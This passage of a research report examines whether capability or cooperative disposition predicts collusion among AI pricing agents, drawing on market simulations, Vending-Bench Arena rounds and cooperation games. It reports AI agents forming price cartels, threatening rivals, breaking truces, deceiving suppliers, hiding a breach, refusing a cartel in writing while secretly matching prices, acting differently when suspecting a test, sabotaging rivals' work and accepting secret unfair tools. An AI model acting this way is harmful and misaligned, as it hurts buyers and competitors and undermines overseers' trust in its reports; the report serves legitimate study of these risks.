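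Reasoning training may help small models price more sensibly. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to reason step by step. In the standard two-seller market, it averaged an index of 0.44 over 20 runs without needing notes. The paper reports that larger versions behaved similarly but gives no figures for them. Lee and Park's ordinary Qwen model of the same size scored −1.29. Reasoning cannot explain the whole difference, because the reasoning model's prompt included a made-up first round in which both sellers charged close to the competitive price.

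The reasoning model's skill also depended on how the problem was worded. When the researchers presented the same problem in mathematical symbols, without words such as price and profit, its average price rose to 2.83 and its index fell to −1.31. If the model had worked out the best price from the incentives, it should have done about as well in either form, so it seems to have relied on business text in its training data.

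Comparing generations of one developer's models doesn't support a steady rise in collusion either. With the profit version of Fish and colleagues' instructions, the far more capable GPT-5.2 captured less of the collusive gain than GPT-4 had.

### A minimum level of skill, but no steady increase

The evidence fits a skill threshold for collusion better than a steady rise with capability. Models below the threshold set prices that make no sense for the seller, either below cost or far above the monopoly price. Only GPT-4 reliably found the best price in the single-seller test, which also fits a threshold. The threshold is probably low by current standards, since a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model passes it, at least when it gets a helpful starting price.

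Above this threshold, no study in which agents could not exchange messages shows collusion rising steadily with capability. Sonnet 4.5 colluded more than GPT-5, Haiku 4.5 ranged from competitive to highly collusive depending on the set-up, and GPT-5.2 earned less than GPT-4. Other factors, including instructions, opening prices and the information each agent receives, may explain some of the wide variation among models above the threshold.

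Punishing undercutting may require a second, higher threshold of capability. In Tran and Yu's test, GPT-5.2 punished undercutting and the open models did not. But one model is not enough to establish a threshold, and Tran and Yu could not separate the model's effect from that of the notes it kept. They also did not test the strongest models from other developers.

None of these studies measured strategic capability separately from pricing behavior. They used a model's size, price, release date or reputation as a proxy, and any of these could obscure a relationship between foresight and collusion. A better test would score each model on planning and on predicting opponents in other games, then run several generations of one model family in the same market, with the same stated costs and the same amount of history. It would also need forced price cuts like those in Tran and Yu.

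## What happens when agents can negotiate with one another?

The agents in the experiments so far had to guess their rivals' intentions from prices. Agents that can exchange messages can ask directly, which makes any collusion between them explicit. Messages also make collusion easier to start, because a seller no longer has to raise its price first without knowing whether anyone will follow. In one of the experiments with people, a chance to talk raised cooperation sharply. Proposing a cartel by email takes little strategic skill, but capability may matter more for what the sellers do once they have agreed.

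### A year of rival vending machines

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation in which rival agents can negotiate. It grew out of Vending-Bench 2, in which one model manages a vending machine business on its own for a simulated year. The model starts with $500, bargains with suppliers, stocks the machine, sets prices and deals with complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it. Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

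In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines in the same location, where they compete for the same customers and can email each other, trade goods and send money. In the July 2026 round, the agents knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. Agents could report rivals to management, but every report got the same automated reply and no action followed, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

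The instructions strongly encourage profit-seeking. In Vending-Bench, the model is told to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. In the Arena test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions also threatened underperforming agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's role in Anthropic's safety testing.

### Cartels and earnings in 2026

Price-fixing appeared early in the year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,017.59 when it ran the business alone, up from the previous best of $5,478.16, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In the Arena, it recruited all three rivals into an agreement to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

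The table covers eight models over the year. Opus and Fable are Anthropic's models, the GPT models are OpenAI's, and Kimi K3 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The line-up changed between rounds, so first place in one round is not equivalent to first place in another. The counts of broken agreements come from the July round.

| Model | Earnings | Price agreements | Agreements broken |
|---|---|---|---|
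| Claude Opus 4.6 | Alone: $8,018, then a record | Recruited all three Arena rivals | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Alone: best score as of early June. Arena: lost to GPT-5.5 | Formed cartels | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Arena: beat Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Never accepted an invitation in the round with Fable 5 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Alone: far below Opus 4.7. Arena: lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, beat Fable 5 | Accepted invitations in the Arena; cartels in 4 of 12 runs elsewhere | – |
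| Claude Fable 5 | Alone: well below Opus 4.7. Arena: last of three | Started every Arena cartel; cartels in 9 of 12 runs elsewhere | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Alone: $11,182, a record. Arena: about $7,000, second of three | Proposed or joined several | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Arena: about $7,400, first of three | Proposed a price floor | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | Arena: about $3,200, last of three | Joined | 1 |

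Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* concludes that capability and this kind of misconduct have gone together in the Claude models. Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 5 fit the pattern because they earned a great deal and fixed prices, and Opus 4.8 fits it with lower earnings and fewer cartels. Fable 5 does not fit, because it earned less than Opus 4.7 but tried to fix prices more often than Opus 4.8. Outside the Claude family, GPT-5.5 won its rounds without joining the cartels it was offered.

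### A weaker model that colluded less

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but performed worse. It sent roughly 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, accepted supplier prices about twice as high, and left its machine mostly empty for long stretches. In the Arena, it priced a Coke well above its competitors' prices and did not lower the price when sales stopped. It still fixed prices, though less often, and Andon Labs found none of the lying or power-seeking it had reported in other recent Claude models.

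Strategic capability could explain both changes, because a model that cannot work out why its Coke isn't selling will also struggle to run a cartel. But much of the poor score seems to come from the model's reasoning setting. At "Max" effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as at "High". The extra text filled its working memory, which the software then had to condense more than twice as often. The model did much better at "High", though still worse than Opus 4.7. The score, a bank balance after a simulated year, measures bookkeeping and memory as well as foresight about rivals.

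Anthropic also trained Opus 4.8 without a component that had taught Opus 4.7 business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, after finding that the component contributed to misbehavior. A co-founder of Andon Labs said in a post listed by Backlist that this explained the weaker result. The change probably lowered the model's skill and improved its conduct at the same time, so comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 can't separate capability from disposition.

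Opus 4.8 could run a cartel competently when it joined one. In one case, it agreed to a rival's proposal, raised its prices for core drinks by about 34% and later noted that the collusion had "held perfectly". It often threatened sellers that strayed from the agreed price. It emailed one of them that Opus 4.8 and another seller had deeper reserves and could outlast it in a price war, openly threatening the punishment that the strict definition of collusion requires. In the experiments without messages, researchers had to look for punishment in small price movements.

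A model's reasons for refusing to collude also help predict whether it will collude in other settings. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 mostly turned down unethical actions because it feared the consequences. It skipped one offer to raise prices together because this was "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains from collusion. An agent that refuses out of fear should collude more when enforcement is weak, and an agent with better foresight will notice weak enforcement sooner. Two models that refused equally often in a test with strict enforcement could therefore behave very differently in the Arena, where the management never acts.

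### A weaker model that colluded more

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) contains the clearest evidence against earnings as a predictor of collusion. Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it finished last and was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

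In separate business simulations that Andon Labs uses internally, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten. The difference is in the same direction as in the Arena runs, but 24 runs are too few to show how large it is.

Part of the gap comes from how much Fable 5 communicated. It sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, and the share about coordination was more than twice as large, so it sent roughly twelve times as many coordination emails or more. An agent that repeatedly proposes cartels to every rival will form more of them than one that waits to be asked, even if it reasons no better, so this looks like a difference in propensity rather than ability.

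Fable 5's written reasoning does not suggest kindness to its rivals either. The model planned to make one competitor a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate that competitor's prices. Early in one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later it considered a price agreement with a rival that could pass as "market stabilization". In another case, according to NeuronFeed, it refused a cartel in writing while planning to match its rivals' prices anyway. A regulator searching emails for an explicit agreement would find a refusal in that last case, and a count of such agreements would miss the collusion.

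Fable 5 therefore fits neither predictor well. Its low earnings are evidence against a simple link between business skill and collusion, and its attempts to dominate a competitor suggest that goodwill doesn't explain its cartels. Strategic capability in the narrower sense of foreseeing how rivals will react might still explain some of them, since a model can do that and yet manage its stock badly, but nobody has scored these models on that ability.

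### Winning without a cartel

GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena in April 2026. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a claim by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that GPT-5.5 used clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman has an interest in that comparison, but the later rounds support part of it. GPT-5.5 also finished ahead of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and declined every cartel that Fable 5 offered.

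If capability alone predicted collusion, GPT-5.5, the strongest competitor in these rounds, would have colluded at least as much as the others. But it may have refused because refusing was more profitable, rather than because it cared about customers or the law. Customers in the Arena almost always pick the cheapest option, so when two sellers agree on a higher price, a third can charge slightly less and take most of the sales.

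Either explanation makes it harder to predict collusion from capability or cooperative disposition alone. If GPT-5.5 refused on principle, disposition mattered among capable models, but that disposition would be respect for rules or concern for buyers, which a test of cooperation between two players does not measure. If it refused out of calculation, capability reduced collusion, as it can when a rival's high price makes undercutting attractive.

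### Agreements made to be broken

In the July 2026 round, the most profitable models proposed cartels and then cheated on them. All three were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, promising that they would all sell out within days. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Sol cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed.

If every customer chose the cheapest bottle, three sellers at $2.15 would each earn about 22 cents per customer on average, while a lone seller at $2.14 would earn 64 cents. The one-cent cut made sense only if there were too few customers for everyone to sell out quickly, but Sol had promised there would be enough.

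The sellers then negotiated while also fighting a price war. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation and then matched its lower price. Sol asked management to punish Opus 5. Opus 5 proposed that each seller stock different products, which would have removed the competition between them, but it turned down another price floor, saying it might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. It later offered a truce while planning in its private reasoning to keep undercutting on the most profitable items. It also broke an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not mention the breach for a week. Across the six runs of the round, Andon Labs counted 11 truces broken by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3.

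Many cartel proposals can therefore result in few working cartels. Opus 5 looks highly collusive if a tester counts proposals, but an agreement that collapses within days may do customers little harm. The collapse may even help them if it leads to a price war. But a breach does not by itself restore competition. At $2.14, a bottle still costs 43% more than its wholesale price, and the price that matters is the one the sellers settle on after the breach.

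The Arena's objective probably makes agreements less stable than they would be in a real market. According to TechRepublic, the task was to make more money than the other models. A seller that cares only about being ahead gains by undercutting first, and it keeps its lead in the price war that follows because its rivals lose as much as it does. The threat of a price war therefore can't deter it, however patient it is. Most firms care about profit itself and would rather share a high price than lead a market where profits have collapsed. The same models might keep more of their promises if their goal were to maximize their own profit.

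Sol's conduct toward customers also suggests that disposition is not a single trait. Sol paid $655 in refunds over the six runs, compared with $8.54 for Opus 5, and still won. Yet Sol had also proposed the price floor. TechFeed reports that in Anthropic's own audit, published at Opus 5's release, the model scored better on misaligned behavior than Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. In the Arena, however, Andon Labs found a good deal of deception by Opus 5 and none by Opus 4.8. An audit of single conversations and a year of competition with weak oversight put models under different pressures, so a good audit score is weak evidence of how a model will behave in the competition.

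### What the models knew, and what customers paid

Many of the models in the Arena knew or suspected they were in a simulation, which could bias the results in either direction. Fable 5 reasoned that it did not need to pay customers who were "part of the simulation anyway", which suggests it would behave better with real ones. Opus 4.8 sometimes worried about what penalties the designers had programmed, which made it more careful. A firm's real pricing agent would have neither thought unless it mistook its job for a test.

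The published results also don't show how much agreements raise prices, which matters most to customers. They give final balances and counts of cartels and broken truces, but no average prices with and without an agreement, and no competitive benchmark. Opus 4.8's 34% increase is an isolated example. Without benchmarks, nobody can calculate a collusion index for the Arena, and high earnings may come from better deals with suppliers as easily as from overcharging.

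If Andon Labs reran a simulated market with the email system switched off, the difference in retail prices would show how much the messages cost buyers and whether the models with the most cartels raised prices the most.

### Copies of one model in a pricing game

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment run with and without messages in a much simpler market. Three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale cost, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on price floors by round 3. In the first round, one agent wrote to the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niche.

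When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but identical prices are weak evidence of it, unlike the agreement the agents made when they could send messages. Competing sellers of the same product also end up charging the same price, close to cost, and Anthropic does not report what price the agents reached.

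Copies of one model tend to act alike, which should make it easier for them to settle on a shared price. Competitors in a real market may lack this advantage. Anthropic also saw this similarity in an early experiment, where 18 of 30 agents building a game together gave their branches of the code the same name.

Similarity between agents can also break cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which ruined their joint earnings. Firms therefore should not assume that two copies of a model will hold a price together for long, though regulators should not rely on them to stop.

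Anthropic's clearest evidence on capability and cooperation comes from a conflict unrelated to pricing. Three copies of a model were told to rewrite the same program in three different languages, without at first knowing about one another. Agents locked each other out of accounts and wrote scripts that killed their rivals' work. Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Anthropic suspects that the older models failed because they did not consider what the others wanted.

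On that account, foresight about others helps agents make peace, and in a market, the equivalent of a truce is the end of a price war. But Anthropic also found that its Mythos models, among the most capable in the test, often locked out their rivals before negotiating. It describes prosociality as independent of other capabilities. The experiment did not test this in a market, where a truce between sellers comes at the buyers' expense.

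### An auction with a chat channel

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the broadest comparison of models that can communicate with one another. Three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds. Each seller named an asking price and each buyer a bid without seeing the others' current offers, and matched pairs traded at the midpoint. Agents could message anyone who accepted messages, or stay silent. The instructions gave each agent the sole goal of maximising its profit over the session, described it as an execution algorithm, and assigned risk checks to another system.

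Models from every major developer used the chat to fix prices. A seller running on Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, told the other sellers to take turns at the highest bid and gave them minimum asking prices. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, read the logs and scored each agent's conduct for illegality from 0 to 10. The share of games with a score of 7 or more ranged from 19% to 75% across 13 models. For three developers, the post covers both a model trained to reason at length before it answers and an ordinary one:

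| Developer | Reasoning models | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4: 75% | Grok 3 Beta: 19% |
| DeepSeek | R1: 71% | V3: 26% |
| OpenAI | o4-mini: 62%; o3: 51% | GPT-4o: 23% |

The gap is large and always in the same direction, so this is the best evidence so far that capability predicts explicit collusion. The pattern is less consistent across developers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons at length, reached 39%, below the 47% of Mistral Medium 3, which does not. All 13 models date from 2025 and span a wide range of ability. Among the stronger models in the 2026 Arena, the ranking by earnings no longer matched the ranking by collusion. Both results would fit the idea that organising a cartel takes a minimum level of skill, like the threshold that the markets without messages suggested.

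The scores should be read with caution. They were judged by o3, which was also one of the models tested. In one game, the post attributes the same message, offering an ask of 70 for a bid of 70, to two different models, so either two sellers wrote the same words or the two were mixed up in the scoring. Different models also seem to have played in the same games, in which case a model's score depends partly on which other models were in the game.

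A high illegality score can also reflect conduct that is not a cartel. When the researchers blocked messages between sellers, some sellers arranged prices with a buyer instead. A seller running on Claude Opus 4 repeated a trade at 52 with the same buyer six times, and o3 scored this 9 out of 10 for illegality. Both sides agreed to that price, and the deal hurt the sellers it undercut. The post does not compare prices with and without the chat. One seller running on Claude Sonnet 4 boasted that the group had pushed trading prices from 66 to 83, but prices in this auction also depended on the buyers' valuations and bids.

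## Does measured cooperativeness predict collusion?

Testing an agent in a simple cooperation game takes much less compute than simulating a market for 300 rounds. Researchers have tested dozens of language models in such games, and the scores differ widely. If models that cooperate in these games also tended to collude with competitors, testers could use the scores as an early warning.

### What the games measure

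The best-known test of cooperativeness is the public goods game. In the version used in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), four players each keep their points or put them into a shared pot, which is doubled and split equally. If everyone starts with 100 points, each contribution gives every player 50, including the contributor. Each player ends up with 200 if all four contribute, but a lone free-rider ends up with 250. A model's score is how often it contributes.

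Other games measure giving, such as how a player divides money with someone who has no say, or costly punishment, such as whether a player pays to reduce the payoff of someone who behaved unfairly. Costly punishment resembles the punishment that sustains collusion, but these games last one round, so a selfish player has no later profit to protect and no reason to punish.

In a newer kind of test, agents hold information that others need and lose nothing by sending it, so the score is how well the group does compared with perfect sharing.

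Like the prisoner's dilemma, these games have no customers.

### Kindness, calculation or incompetence

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest comparison of models. It covers 25 models, some from early 2026, and 38 games, ten of which are scored for cooperation. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

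Models with similar average cooperation rates can cooperate for different reasons. The models knew that a game would last ten rounds, so cooperating in the last round could not benefit them later. Gemini 3 Pro, whose overall rate was 56%, cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10. This looks like calculation, since it cooperated only while its partner could still retaliate. Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round and still did so 57% of the time in the last, which looks more like goodwill. But Affonso concedes that models with this pattern may just not have applied backward induction.

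Low scores are just as ambiguous. GPT-5 Nano defected from the start, which could mean it was selfish or never considered later rounds. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 22% of the time after its partner defected and 14% after its partner cooperated, which neither kindness nor strategy explains.

High scores can also come from a tendency to cooperate whatever the payoffs. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in prisoner's dilemmas where one player moves after seeing the other's choice. GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time when it moved first and 98% of the time in reply to cooperation, compared with 30% and 31% for 112 people. Its rate hardly changed with the payoffs, while people cooperated more when the payoffs favored it more.

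Calculation, habit and kindness should lead sellers to behave differently. A calculating seller would keep prices high only while its rival could punish it for undercutting, whereas a seller acting from habit might keep them high even when it could undercut safely. Among people, generosity in a dictator game predicted cooperation only where cooperation was unprofitable, so even a measure that isolates kindness may do little to predict behavior in markets where high prices are profitable.

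### Reasoning models score lower

Li and Shirado compared ordinary models with versions trained or set to reason at length before answering. They ran each game 100 times per model. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025. The arrows in the table point from the ordinary model to the reasoning one.

| Models | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributions to the public good |
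|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Giving fell in every family, but the size of the drop depended on the developer. Claude barely changed in two of the games, while DeepSeek V3 rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning. The OpenAI and Google reasoning models punished less in all three punishment games, whereas those from DeepSeek and Anthropic punished less in one and more in the other two.

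The researchers also made GPT-4o itself reason in steps, and with 15 steps its contributions fell from 96% to 33%. GPT-4o wrote the steps, and in one trial the last step was to "ensure self-interest", so some of the drop may come from the content of the steps rather than from longer reasoning.

A selfish player that refuses to cooperate in these single-round games might still collude in a repeated market. In Li and Shirado's ten-round version, which is closer to that situation, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding. The agents were told only that future interactions were uncertain, so o1 may not have inferred that the game was repeated.

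Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a longer game with seven agents and 15 rounds. Each agent had 20 tokens per round, and the shared pot grew by 60% before the agents split it. Agents could also join a group whose members rewarded or punished one another. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target. The prompts gave the agents no goal. All the models came out in 2024 or January 2025.

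| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Share of free-riders (5 tokens or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

Although the reasoning models contributed less as a group, o3-mini contributed more on average as its reasoning effort rose. But at high effort, its agents earned about 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed. They also had the highest ratio of punishments to rewards of any model, and the punishments probably cancelled out the gains from contributing.

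The effect of reasoning seems smaller in later models. Affonso tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a thinking mode, and their cooperation rates differed by half a point and two points, respectively. The 2024 models are therefore not good evidence that making a current system more capable also makes it less cooperative.

### Unwilling or unable to help

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested free sharing among ten copies of a model. Over 20 rounds, the copies worked on tasks that each needed four pieces of information held by others. They were told to maximise the group's revenue. Sending a piece cost nothing and earned the sender nothing. A simple program that requested, shared and submitted everything at once completed 204 tasks.

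Of the eight models, all from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, reaching 79% of that number. OpenAI's o3 reached 17%, while the smaller o3-mini reached 50%. Performance barely correlated (0.16) with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two answers is better. But with eight models, only a correlation above about 0.7 would have been statistically significant, and users' votes do not measure strategic capability.

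The researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from inability. In one condition, software sent every necessary request, so the agents only had to answer. In the other, it answered every request, so the agents only had to ask for information and submit their tasks.

| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated (tests willingness) | Answers automated (tests ability) |
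|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash have similar scores in the ordinary game for different reasons. GPT-5 mini could do the work but withheld information, while Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information but could not do the work. They would seem equally cooperative to someone who saw only the ordinary score.

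The method works less well for o3-mini, which did much worse when the software sent its requests than when it sent its own. Unwillingness is a poor explanation, because o3-mini answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game. It may have handled the large number of automatic requests badly. The split also doesn't explain why o3-mini did three times as well as o3, since the two performed almost equally in both automated conditions.

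The case that o3 was unwilling is stronger because its private reasoning supports that reading. About 39% of its notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no trading. A bonus worth 10% of a task's value for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output. An agent that helps once it is rewarded for helping is responding to incentives, which a seller also needs to do to collude for profit.

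### The scores beside the market results

If reasoning lowers cooperativeness scores while making models better at collusion, the scores would predict collusion in the wrong direction. Some models have been tested for both cooperativeness and collusion, which allows a rough check. In the table, the second model of each pair is the reasoning model or the one from a more expensive tier. The auction figures cover games with a chat channel and give the share in which a judge model rated the agent's conduct highly illegal. The other collusion figures are indices from markets without messages.

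| Pair | Cooperativeness | Collusion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | Public goods: 23% → 0% | Auction: 26% → 71% |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | Sequential prisoner's dilemma: 97% → near 0% | Auction: 23% → 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Sonnet 4.5 | Affonso's games: about 40% → 70% | Two sellers: 0.08 → 0.79 |
| GPT-5 nano → Claude Haiku 4.5 | Affonso's games: 1.5% → about 40% | Four sellers: −0.15 → 0.79 |

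Collusion rises in all four rows, while cooperativeness rises in two and falls in two. A crude judgment of capability therefore predicts collusion better here than cooperativeness does.

This is weak evidence. The scores come from different studies with different prompts, and Haiku 4.5 appears in two of the four pairs. GPT-5 nano's index was negative mostly because it charged too much. In Affonso's experiments, the frontier models, including Sonnet 4.5, played only against fixed programs, several of them cooperative, whereas the smaller models also played against one another, so some of the gap between Haiku and Sonnet may come from the difference in opponents. The pattern also fails among the vending-machine agents, where GPT-5.5 won its rounds and declined every cartel.

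The 25 models in Affonso's study scored similarly on coordination and depth of strategic reasoning, but their cooperation rates differed 48-fold. If the leading models are about equally capable, disposition is an obvious candidate for explaining why some collude more than others. Affonso concludes that certifying agents on capability benchmarks would miss what matters most, which is whether they cooperate and build trust.

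The experiments by Keppo and colleagues count against cooperative disposition as the explanation for collusion, at least in the 32-billion-parameter model they tested. Two copies of the model priced competitively when told that only the current round mattered, whereas cooperative sellers would have charged more. The same model raised its prices when told to be patient. Its score in a cooperation game would be the same either way, so it could not predict the difference. However, an instruction to maximise profit may have suppressed any cooperative disposition the model had.

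### One model with three dispositions

A better test would put the same agents through both a cooperation game and a market. Lu and colleagues came close to this by training two variants of GPT-4o on 400 worked examples each. One variant's examples maximised its own payoff. The other's gave equal weight to its own payoff and to what it would earn if the other player acted as it does, an idea inspired by Immanuel Kant. Both variants and the original model then set prices in a repeated market with two sellers, under one prompt that hinted at collusion and another that stressed competition.

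| Agent | Cooperation in reply to cooperation | Price when the prompt hinted at collusion | Price when the prompt stressed competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 98% | Highest, close to monopoly | Slightly above competitive |
| Self-interested variant | 0% | Moderately above competitive | Competitive |
| Moral variant | 89% | Lowest, but above competitive | Well below competitive |

The two cooperative agents set the highest and the lowest prices, with the selfish one in between, so cooperation scores did not predict how the three ranked on price. The choice of score also matters. All three cooperated at least 97% of the time when they moved first, so that measure barely distinguishes them.

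The experiment shows that disposition can change prices when the underlying model is the same. It cannot show whether capability predicts prices better, because the three agents share one base model from 2024 and probably differed little in strategic capability.

### Concern for a partner and concern for buyers

The original GPT-4o and the moral variant both treated a partner well, but a market also has buyers. The earlier formula for kind sellers can include them. Suppose that each seller maximises its own profit, plus w times its rival's profit, plus v times the buyers' benefit, meaning the difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay. The one-round price in the standard market becomes

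**price = 1 + 0.25(1 − v) ÷ [1 − (1 + w)q]**

where q is again the fraction of potential buyers that each seller serves.

| Weight on rival (w) | Weight on buyers (v) | One-round price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.47 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Sellers that care about each other but not about buyers collude. Sellers that care equally about each other and buyers charge slightly less than selfish competitors, and those that value everyone as much as themselves charge only their cost. A prisoner's dilemma has no buyers, so a seller that puts weight w = 0.5 on other sellers and v = 0 on buyers would behave the same in it as one with w = 0.5 and v = 0.5. A score from the game therefore cannot distinguish a disposition that raises prices from one that lowers them.

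This account doesn't easily explain Lu and colleagues' moral variant. A seller that asks what it would earn if its rival did the same has a reason to raise prices. In the standard market, giving that question half the weight leads to a price of 1.71, the same as w = 0.5. But the moral variant set the lowest prices. Perhaps training taught it a broader idea of fairness that included buyers, although the training examples never mentioned them.

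### Accepting an advantage known to be unfair

Willingness to harm outsiders is also a disposition, and it is closer to what collusion requires than generosity to a partner is. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, measured it by offering agents a secret tool in four-player games, including a bluffing card game. An agent could accept either a private channel to one other player or private hints for the two of them. The agent was told that the tool was secret and unfair to the others, and was free to refuse it.

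Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted at least 98% of the time. The researchers later repeated the card-game offers with four models from 2026 and also tried a neutral description, which kept the tool private and exclusive but did not mention unfairness. Each cell shows acceptance of the channel, then of the hints.

| Model | Described as unfair | Described neutrally |
|---|---|---|
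| Seven open models, 7 billion parameters and up | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 | 100%, 98–100% | 100%, 100% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0%, 0% | 58%, 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0%, 0% | 100%, 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10%, 28% | 100%, 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6%, 68% | 100%, 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0%, 0% | 100%, 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100%, 0% | 100%, 100% |

Acceptance had no simple relationship to capability. The smallest models accepted everything, and most of the 2026 models were more selective when the offer mentioned unfairness. Yet Opus 5 accepted the unfair channel every time, while the older Sonnet 4.5 always refused it. Reminders of ethical concerns cut acceptance to 16% or less among the larger models, but three of the four smallest still accepted more than half the time. Small models may not have understood what they were agreeing to, so their acceptance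 could reflect incompetence as much as bad character.

Accepting the tools affected the other players. Zeng and Rudzicz had four of the small open models keep playing with the tools. In the card game, agents with a secret channel challenged other players' claims 31% of the time, down from 98%, and their average score per game rose from 10.3 to 31.8.

This disposition may predict explicit collusion. Opus 5 made price agreements in the vending-machine competition and GPT-5.5 did not, which is consistent with their answers to the unfair channel. But Sol proposed a price floor even though it refused the channel 94% of the time, and three models from one competition are too few to be conclusive. A model can also behave better overall than its predecessor and still fix prices, as Opus 4.8 did.

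It seems a worse guide to tacit collusion. Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer labelled unfair, yet it had the highest collusion index of the nine models in the standard market without messages. Two agents can both charge 1.92 and watch each other do so without accepting a secret or breaking a stated rule. The neutral descriptions are closer to that situation, and Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time it was described that way. To check that it was not just agreeing to everything, Zeng and Rudzicz offered harmless tools in the same neutral words. Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5 72B accepted these at most 37% of the time.

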